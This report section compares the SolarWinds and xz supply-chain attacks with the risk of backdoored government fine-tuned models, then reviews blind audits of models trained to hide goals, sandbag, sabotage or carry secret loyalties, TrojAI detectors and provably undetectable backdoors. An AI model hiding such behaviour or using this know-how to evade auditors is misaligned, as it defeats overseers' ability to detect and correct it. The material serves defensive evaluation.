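SolarWinds' Orion software monitors computer networks, and administrators commonly give it wide privileges over the systems it monitors. This made it a valuable target, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the intruders got into the company's network as early as January 2019. SolarWinds never learned exactly how they got in. In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could insert code into Orion, and they put the real backdoor into versions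 released between March and June 2020.

Software companies keep their source code in a repository, a shared store that records each change and who made it. A build server turns a copy of that code into the program customers install. The intruders attacked SolarWinds' build server and left the repository alone. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that helped investigate, describes a program hidden on the server. When an Orion build started, the hidden program replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the build. The intruders also took care that the swap would not make a build fail, because a failure would have led SolarWinds' developers to look for the cause.

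A reviewer could therefore have read every line in the repository and found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished file with its genuine certificate, so the signature check passed too. If the build server had also produced a provenance record, that record would probably have listed the right source code, since the intruders controlled the server.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor, though the press often reported 18,000 as the number hacked. Some customers never installed the update. Others ran it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. Among the rest, the intruders seem to have chosen a small number of targets.

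By January 2021, CISA (2021) and its partner agencies had identified fewer than ten US government agencies with further intrusions. CyberScoop later reported a total of nine agencies and roughly 100 companies. That total may include victims the intruders reached without Orion, because CISA also found that they had sometimes guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator accounts.

FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered the backdoor. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the investigation began in late November 2020 with an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee had not registered the phone. More than 100 people worked on the investigation. After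 exhausting almost every other lead on how the intruders had got in, they took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12, about nine months after the first backdoored release.

### xz

xz is a free compression tool found on most Linux systems, and many other programs use its code library. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years without pay. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan came to share control of the project.

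Jia Tan sent a small first contribution in October 2021. A second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, a safeguard meant to expose tampering, and more useful work followed. In 2022 other people began writing to the project's mailing list to complain about slow progress and urge Collin to hand over to someone else. Their email addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet, so Cox thinks the attacker probably invented these people. Collin, who was unwell, reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project" and said that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release.

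In February 2024, Jia Tan put most of the backdoor into the public repository, disguised as test files that nobody could have reviewed by reading. The part that activated it went only into the release archive, the package of source code that Linux distributors download and compile. Release archives often contain a few files that the repository doesn't, so an extra file was not suspicious in itself. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on an affected server without logging in.

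Some automated checks produced warnings, but Jia Tan was in a position to explain them away. In 2023, Jia Tan had changed the settings of a Google testing service so that it sent bug reports on xz to Jia Tan. In March 2024, users of Red Hat's versions of Linux began seeing memory errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection, and quietly replaced the backdoor files the next day.

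Andres Freund, a software engineer, had meanwhile noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a refused login took 0.807 seconds in tests with the new xz and 0.299 seconds without it. Freund, who said in the same message that he was not a security researcher, first suspected Debian's own package and then traced the fault to xz. He warned distributors privately on March 28 and the public the next day, less than five weeks after the first backdoored release.

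By then the backdoor had reached mostly test and preview versions of Linux. Red Hat concluded that the backdoor had affected few systems and found no evidence of further tampering on them. As a precaution, the company still reinstalled any of its own machines that ran the affected versions.

### Valid signatures and older files

SolarWinds itself released the backdoored updates, so their signatures were valid. Customers were mistaken only if they took the signatures as proof that the files were safe.

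In the xz case, the attacker was the person releasing the file. Replying to Freund's message, Liguori (2024) judged that this person clearly had access to the signing key and could have altered older archives too, and advised against trusting anything on the project's website. Similarly, if a contractor's release engineer turned out to be working for somebody else, the agency would have to question every adapter that engineer had signed, including those from years earlier. It could clear the older adapters more easily if someone other than the engineer had kept their hashes from the time of delivery.

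### Comparing independent builds

A software build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible at first, because the tools insert details such as the time or the name of a folder. Once developers remove these differences, two people can build the program separately and compare hashes.

A second build on an uncompromised server could have exposed the change to Orion. The repository was clean, so the second build would have produced a file without the backdoor, and the hashes of the two files would have differed. SolarWinds has since started building its software in three environments with separate user credentials and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

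The benefit depends on how separate the environments really are. Suppose an intruder has a chance q of controlling any one of k environments, and a chance c of finding a shared weakness, such as one administrator's password, that opens all of them. The chance of controlling every environment is then:

P = c + (1 − c) × q^k

With three fully separate environments and q at 10 per cent, P is 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a shared weakness, P rises to about 2.1 per cent, and adding a fourth environment barely lowers it. The numbers are invented, but they show why an agency should worry more about shared accounts than about the number of repeat builds.

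For xz, the result depends on which source the second builder uses. Two distributors who each downloaded the release archive and compiled it the same way could have got identical files, both with the backdoor, just as two training runs on the same poisoned data can match. A distributor who built from the public repository instead would have left out the part that activated the backdoor. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund reported the backdoor, and Haiku, another operating system, made a similar change two days later.

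Comparing the archive with the repository would also have revealed the altered file, though somebody would have had to pick it out from the harmless differences. But Jia Tan had left the activating part out of the repository. If a maintainer put it there too, the two copies would match and a comparison would not reveal it. More people might see it in the repository, but nobody had recognised the disguised test files, which had been there for over a month.

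### How much was luck

The Intercept (2024) fairly describes Freund as having spotted the xz backdoor inadvertently. He might not have looked if the backdoor had run faster. The attack could also have gone unnoticed by chance. Developers of another Linux component were already removing its link to xz to simplify their software, and Cox thinks this change would have defeated the backdoor. The attacker may have been rushing to get the release out before that happened.

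FireEye relied less on luck, because it had an alert for new phones, staff who followed up a routine alert, and specialists who could take a commercial program apart. Few customers have all three. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, told a Senate hearing that the government's "multibillion-dollar" cyber defences had not detected the hack before FireEye did. There had been earlier chances to detect it. According to SC Media, SolarWinds later realised that two customers' support inquiries had probably been connected with the attack.

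The large number of victims also made discovery more likely. If each of 100 victims had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding the backdoor, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 63 per cent. A government fine-tune may have only one customer, which would leave the chance at 1 per cent.

Investigators need old records as well. GAO found that agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence they could collect. CISA advised organisations that rebuilt their Orion servers to keep logs for at least 180 days. When SolarWinds learned of the backdoor, logs covering the previous 180 days would have gone back only to mid-June, missing the first three months of infected releases. A model may be in use for more than 180 days before anyone suspects it, so a contractor should keep its training records for at least as long as the agency uses the model.

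### Executive Order 14028 and its partial reversal

On May 12, 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which the law firm Akin Gump describes as a direct response to incidents such as SolarWinds. The order, The White House's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), states that commercial software often lacked "adequate controls to prevent tampering by malicious actors". Biden ordered new guidance on secure software development and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to restrict agencies to software from suppliers that attested to following the guidance. Attestation here means a company's signed statement about its own practices, unlike the evidence that secure hardware produces about a single run.

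OMB issued the requirement in September 2022, but the White House did not approve the standard form until March 2024, the month Freund exposed the xz backdoor, according to MeriTalk. The system was also weak. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that no federal procurement rule obliged suppliers to provide the form. Agencies had to collect it themselves, and CISA had no official role in checking that the answers were complete.

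In his last week in office, Biden tried to add checks through a January order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers would have sent CISA their attestations and supporting evidence, CISA would have verified a sample, and the government would have published the results. Biden also acknowledged in the order that good development practices were not enough to stop a determined foreign state, and that suppliers had to secure the delivery of their software too.

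President Trump deleted the provisions on checking attestations in June 2025. His order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), kept a planned update to the government's secure development framework, which was to cover delivery as well as development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* noted that three procurement rules meant to carry out the 2021 order were then still pending.

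The attestation requirement ended on January 23, 2026, when OMB director Vought rescinded it and a companion policy in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored the risk from insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may still use the attestation form or require a bill of materials, but they don't have to.

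Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, replied that its members had not found the form especially burdensome. The group's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's framework. The government has continued to publish advice. In July 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 recommendations for what a bill of materials should contain (Smith, 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*). It also gave agencies guidance on assessing, patching and contributing to open-source software (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*).

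### Would the rules have stopped either attack?

Both attacks suggest that a signed statement would have done little by itself. SolarWinds' managers did not know about the intruders, so they could have attested to their practices in good faith while the build server was inserting the backdoor. The supporting evidence that Biden wanted in 2025 might have been more useful, because it could have revealed weak controls. After the attack, SolarWinds promised to limit staff access more consistently and require stronger logins in more places, which suggests that an inspector could have found weaknesses beforehand. But CISA planned to check only a sample, and an inspector reviewing a company's procedures might still have missed a program hidden on one server.

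The xz project had no supplier in the usual sense. Collin was a volunteer with no government contract, and by 2024 the attacker was publishing the releases and would presumably have signed any attestation. A company that sold a product containing xz could have attested honestly to its own practices.

Bills of materials would not have prevented either attack, since they would correctly have listed Orion or xz as a component, but they would have made the response faster. When CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion products on December 13, 2020, each agency had to know where it was running them. After Freund's message, administrators had to find two particular versions of xz, which another package might have installed without their knowledge.

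Of these measures, only comparing independent builds would have had a good chance of catching the SolarWinds change before release, and only building from the repository would have disabled the xz backdoor. Both are inferences from how the attacks worked, because nobody seems to have tried either measure in time. Vought's memo requires neither, but an agency can require them in its own contracts. An agency buying models for classified use would have had to do so even if the memo had required them, because most of the amended 2025 order does not apply to national security systems.

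### What carries over to fine-tuning

| Stage of fine-tuning | Lesson from the two cases | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | People stop checking a colleague who does good work | A long-serving labeller's examples may go unread | xz's files were public, while only a few people can see an agency's data |
| Installing packages | A release archive can differ from the public code | The contractor can build packages from the repository and compare archives | This does not catch bad code in the repository itself |
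| Training | A second build can expose a change made during the first | A separate team can repeat the run and compare hashes | Honest runs often differ unless engineers have made training repeatable |
| Signing and release | A valid signature does not make a file sound | The same is true of an adapter | Analysts can take a suspect program apart, but cannot read weights that way |
| Testing | The attacker received and explained away the bug reports | Test failures should also go to someone who did not prepare the data | A model's odd answer may have no identifiable cause |
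| Use | Users noticed side effects, or investigated a break-in | Staff need a way to report oddities, and old records to check them against | A backdoor in the weights need not slow the model or contact anyone |

The packages used in fine-tuning are ordinary software, so the xz lessons apply to them directly. A contractor might unknowingly use a package maintained by one tired volunteer. The personnel lesson applies less fully, because an investigator would have looked into the past of anyone with a clearance, whereas nobody in the xz project had to meet Jia Tan or check who Jia Tan was. However, a small contractor would recognize the pressure on Collin. A team of four with a deadline is likely to welcome a colleague who volunteers for extra work, including reviewing the test failures.

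The comparison with software is weakest for the weights themselves. FireEye's specialists could decompile Orion into readable code and find the part that didn't belong. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training script. A reviewer could read all of both and still not know how the model would behave, because training produces the weights from all the examples together and does not record which example led to which weight.

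A backdoored model may also lack the side effects that exposed the other two attacks. The xz backdoor slowed logins because the computer had extra instructions to run. An adapter of a given size needs the same number of multiplications whether or not someone has poisoned it, so its answers would arrive just as quickly. Orion's backdoor had to contact its operators over the internet, but a model backdoor that alters orders for spare parts would not need to. A closed network would help mainly against a backdoor designed to leak secrets.

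Software also tends to have a right answer that a tester can check. If someone compresses a file with xz and then decompresses it, the result must match the original exactly. But when the maintenance model recommends one supplier's pump, the cause could be tampering, or the pump could be the best one for the job. An expert might be able to defend several different orders. Repeating the training run allows an exact comparison, but it wouldn't expose bad examples that a trusted labeller had written into the declared dataset. The agency would then have only the model's answers to judge by.

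## Can tests find a hidden behaviour that nobody has described?

Judging a model by its answers is hardest when the testers don't know what a bad answer would look like. Researchers tested most of the backdoor detectors described earlier on backdoors they had planted themselves, so they knew roughly what to look for, but a government customer would not. Blind audits provide better evidence. In these audits, one group plants a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

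### Blind audits

In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged four teams of researchers to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. The goal was reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when a larger system pooled the findings of many runs. In single runs, the agent tended to fixate on an early guess. Tools that examine the model's internal calculations and a search of its training data were key to success. An agency could search its own fine-tuning data, but usually not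 the data used to train a commercial base model.

That exercise included no benign models, so it couldn't show how often auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on certain tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and three were benign but could have harmless quirks. A blue team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one correctly. It flagged all three benign models and missed one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

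In a practice round, when the red team made only a token effort to evade detection, questioning the models mostly worked, though it missed one sandbagging model. The contrast suggests that testing detectors only on attackers who aren't trying to hide overstates how well they work. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

The false alarms matter for government work because ordinary fine-tuning also produces quirks. A model trained on years of mechanics' reports will pick up the mechanics' abbreviations and habits, and an outside tester may not know which are normal.

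Anthropic's auditing did much better against models that made no attempt to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. One human auditor, working from about 2,100 test conversations that an automated agent had generated, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The averages obscured clear evidence against the other two, which the auditor found by reading the worst conversations, those with the highest scores. An agency that pays for an automated audit should ask to see these conversations as well as the scores.

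| Exercise | Effort to hide the behaviour | Auditors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Model trained to keep its goal secret | Four teams | Three teams found the goal |
| Taylor and colleagues, practice round | Token effort | One team, 40 person-hours | One of two sandbaggers missed |
| Taylor and colleagues, final round | Serious effort | One team, 160 person-hours, then 80 more | One of five models classified correctly, then two |
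| Treutlein and colleagues | None | One person and an automated agent, two hours | All five models classified correctly |

Detection also depends on what the auditor already knows. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that fixed sets of questions never exposed models' secret loyalty to one politician unless the auditors knew which politician, and rarely did even then. The study did not test methods that use the models' weights.

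### A benchmark of 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test to let researchers compare auditing tools. AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and four differently trained models for each. An AI agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right, which is a generous rule. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

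With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. The types had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. A government tester would not know which training method an attacker had used, or therefore which average to expect.

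Tools that read a model's internal calculations did worse than the best questioning tools. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, they did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. This was partly because the agent used their evidence poorly. When one tool's output pointed to programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent kept asking the model generic questions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably use the same evidence better.

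One of the 14 behaviours resembles a backdoor aimed at a single customer. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the tools that read the model's internal calculations helped. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An agency with any other tool might reasonably have concluded that the model was fine.

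### TrojAI

The longest public effort to test detectors blind was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme, which calls backdoors "Trojans", began in 2020, and its final results appeared in January 2026. Competing teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, and separate evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*).

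One approach used statistics on the weights, which was fast but became less reliable as models grew. The other worked backwards to the trigger, which took much more computing but was arguably the most successful method. Detectors of both kinds easily overfitted to the peculiarities of one round's models and did worse on others. Many could handle a new model architecture but worked less well when the evaluators changed how they trained the models. Lelle's weight-based detector for adapters, published in May 2026, had a similar weakness because it needed recalibrating for each base model.

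In the language model round, the best detectors from four teams separated trojaned models from clean ones perfectly, but that test included only trojans that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. The sample was small, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker trojans had made little difference. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on further training to make a backdoor harmless. In the persistence experiments described earlier, clean training often left a backdoor that worked only some of the time, and these detectors may be worst at finding that kind.

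Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans in clean models. For example, if most of the cows in an image classifier's training data are on grass, the classifier may rely on the grass to recognise them, and someone could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness that nobody planted. For a customer investigating a contractor, this is a false alarm, though the weakness may still need fixing.

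Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest ones. They are probably right about how much computing it takes to search a very large model for triggers, but the TrojAI programme did not test models with more than seven billion weights, so its results neither confirm nor refute their judgement.

### What "undetectable" means in theory

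No practical test can detect certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. The paper defines "undetectable" in two ways, depending on what the tester can see.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. "Undetectable" here means that a tester who can only query the model has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A method is efficient if the time it needs stays manageable as the problem grows.

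The other meaning is much stronger. The tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and for every efficient test:

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter in practice. Any test that catches 5 per cent of the backdoored models would then also flag about 5 per cent of the clean ones, so its verdict would be worthless. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, known as random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard: one related to lattices for the first kind of model, and one about finding hidden structure in random data for the second. A fast way of solving those problems would undo the result.

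Language models have many layers and learn them all in training, so this full-access proof does not apply to them. The query-only result is more general, but it does not apply to a customer who has the weights. The theorem also shows only that such backdoors can exist, and a real attacker may use something cruder. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that attacks through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing defences can pick up the statistical traces.

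Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a limit on what poisoned data can do. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, the model must learn from those labels which inputs trigger it. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's models both applied a learnable rule with 85 to 94 per cent accuracy, but did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard rule.

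Kaneko's result doesn't make it easier for a tester to discover a backdoor. The defender needs a supply of inputs that set off the backdoor, and anyone who has those already knows that it exists. The proof is about working out the full rule for which inputs set it off after it has been discovered, perhaps in order to block them all.

It also doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights directly, and Kaneko notes that other researchers have built cryptographic backdoors into language models that way. Repeating the training run would expose such an edit, though. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest verified training as a remedy. They add a condition that matters for contracts: the customer, or several independent parties, should supply the random numbers, since the trainer could otherwise choose them dishonestly.

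### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that an agency thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has tampered with its model, and that its test wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance of tampering is:

P(tampered | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance, before the test, that a model has been tampered with, f is the false alarm rate, and d is the detection rate, the share of tampered models that the test catches. For example, 100 of 10,000 such models might be tampered with and the other 9,900 clean. All the percentages below are illustrative.

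| Detection rate | Tampered models that pass | Clean models that pass | Chance of tampering after a clean result | Chance of tampering after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9,405 | 0.11% | 15% |
| 30% | 70 | 9,405 | 0.74% | 6% |
| 5% | 95 | 9,405 | 1% | 1% |

A clean result from the 90 per cent test cuts the risk to about a ninth of its previous level, while one from the 30 per cent test cuts it by only about a quarter. The bottom row shows the case that Goldwasser and colleagues proved possible, where the test flags tampered and clean models equally often and the agency learns nothing. Even with the best test in the table, most alarms are false, so an agency shouldn't accuse a contractor on the basis of a single alarm.

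The agency can measure the false alarm rate on clean adapters it has trained itself. If the test flagged none of 60 adapters, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 5 per cent.

The detection rate can't be measured in a similar way, because that would take a fair sample of the backdoors that real attackers plant, and nobody has one. Researchers substitute their own, so the result depends on which ones they choose. On AuditBench, changing only the training method more than halved the average success rate. A spy who knew the test would presumably pick whatever kind of backdoor it was worst at finding. If a supplier quotes a detection rate of 90 per cent, that figure is for the supplier's own collection of backdoors, and the agency can't tell whether the top row of the table applies or the middle one.

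### The case for optimism

Testers may be able to catch more tampered models by combining several tests. Suppose three tests each catch 30 per cent of tampered models, independently of each other. Together they would catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and a clean result from all three would lower the chance of tampering from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The false alarm rate would also rise, from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. But if all three tests miss the same backdoors, the second and third add nothing.

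There is some evidence that different tests find different things. In TrojAI, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains were less consistent on new kinds of model. In AuditBench, giving the agent summaries from a separate automated auditor raised its success with one behaviour from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but its success with another fell from 60 to 37. The agent relied too heavily on the summaries and explored less for itself. It seems better to run such tests separately and compare their findings at the end.

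Full access to the adapter and its base model should help too. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models are narrow fine-tunes, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerged gradually. A government fine-tune is also narrow. In earlier work they cite, an agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately by comparing the model's internal calculations before and after fine-tuning than by asking questions. But the agency already knows that its maintenance model was trained on maintenance reports. It needs to find a small bad part of that training, which is harder than naming its overall subject.

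Tests can probably find hidden behaviour planted by a careless attacker. An outsider who poisons some of the data without knowing which tests will follow has to get past all of them. But an insider may know which tests the agency uses, so the agency should choose at least some of them itself and not tell the contractor which ones.

### A contest on government-style fine-tunes

A blind contest could replace much of this guesswork. Banerjee and Aarne have proposed that specialist firms try to corrupt models under government supervision, and TrojAI showed how to keep the test models secret. An agency most needs a detection rate for fine-tunes like its own, built on a current base model, and neither provides one.

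The organisers could train 80 adapters on unclassified maintenance records. Sixty would be clean, though some of these would have innocent quirks, such as a tendency to give short answers. Several independent teams would plant harmless hidden behaviours in the other 20, knowing which detectors exist and trying to evade them. The auditors would not know how many models had hidden behaviours or what those behaviours were. Some auditors could only query the models, while others would also get the weights, the base model and the training data.

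Twenty tampered models would be enough to distinguish the two detection rates in the worked example. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 68 to 99 per cent if the auditors caught 18, and from about 12 to 54 per cent if they caught six. The organisers could publish these rates without revealing the planted behaviours, so they could reuse the same models.

The auditors' time would probably cost more than the computing. At the pace of the UK team's first attempt, 80 models would take 2,560 person-hours, more than a year's work for one person. At the pace of Anthropic's auditor, they would take about 32 hours, not counting the automated agent's work, but that auditor was looking for sabotage that wasn't concealed. The contest would show how much of the extra time is worth paying for.

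It could not reproduce everything a foreign intelligence service might do, and somebody would have to repeat it as base models changed. But it would measure how much access to the weights helps auditors. If auditors with the weights caught 18 of the 20 and those limited to queries caught six, an agency would have good reason to reject a supplier that refused to let cleared testers examine the weights.
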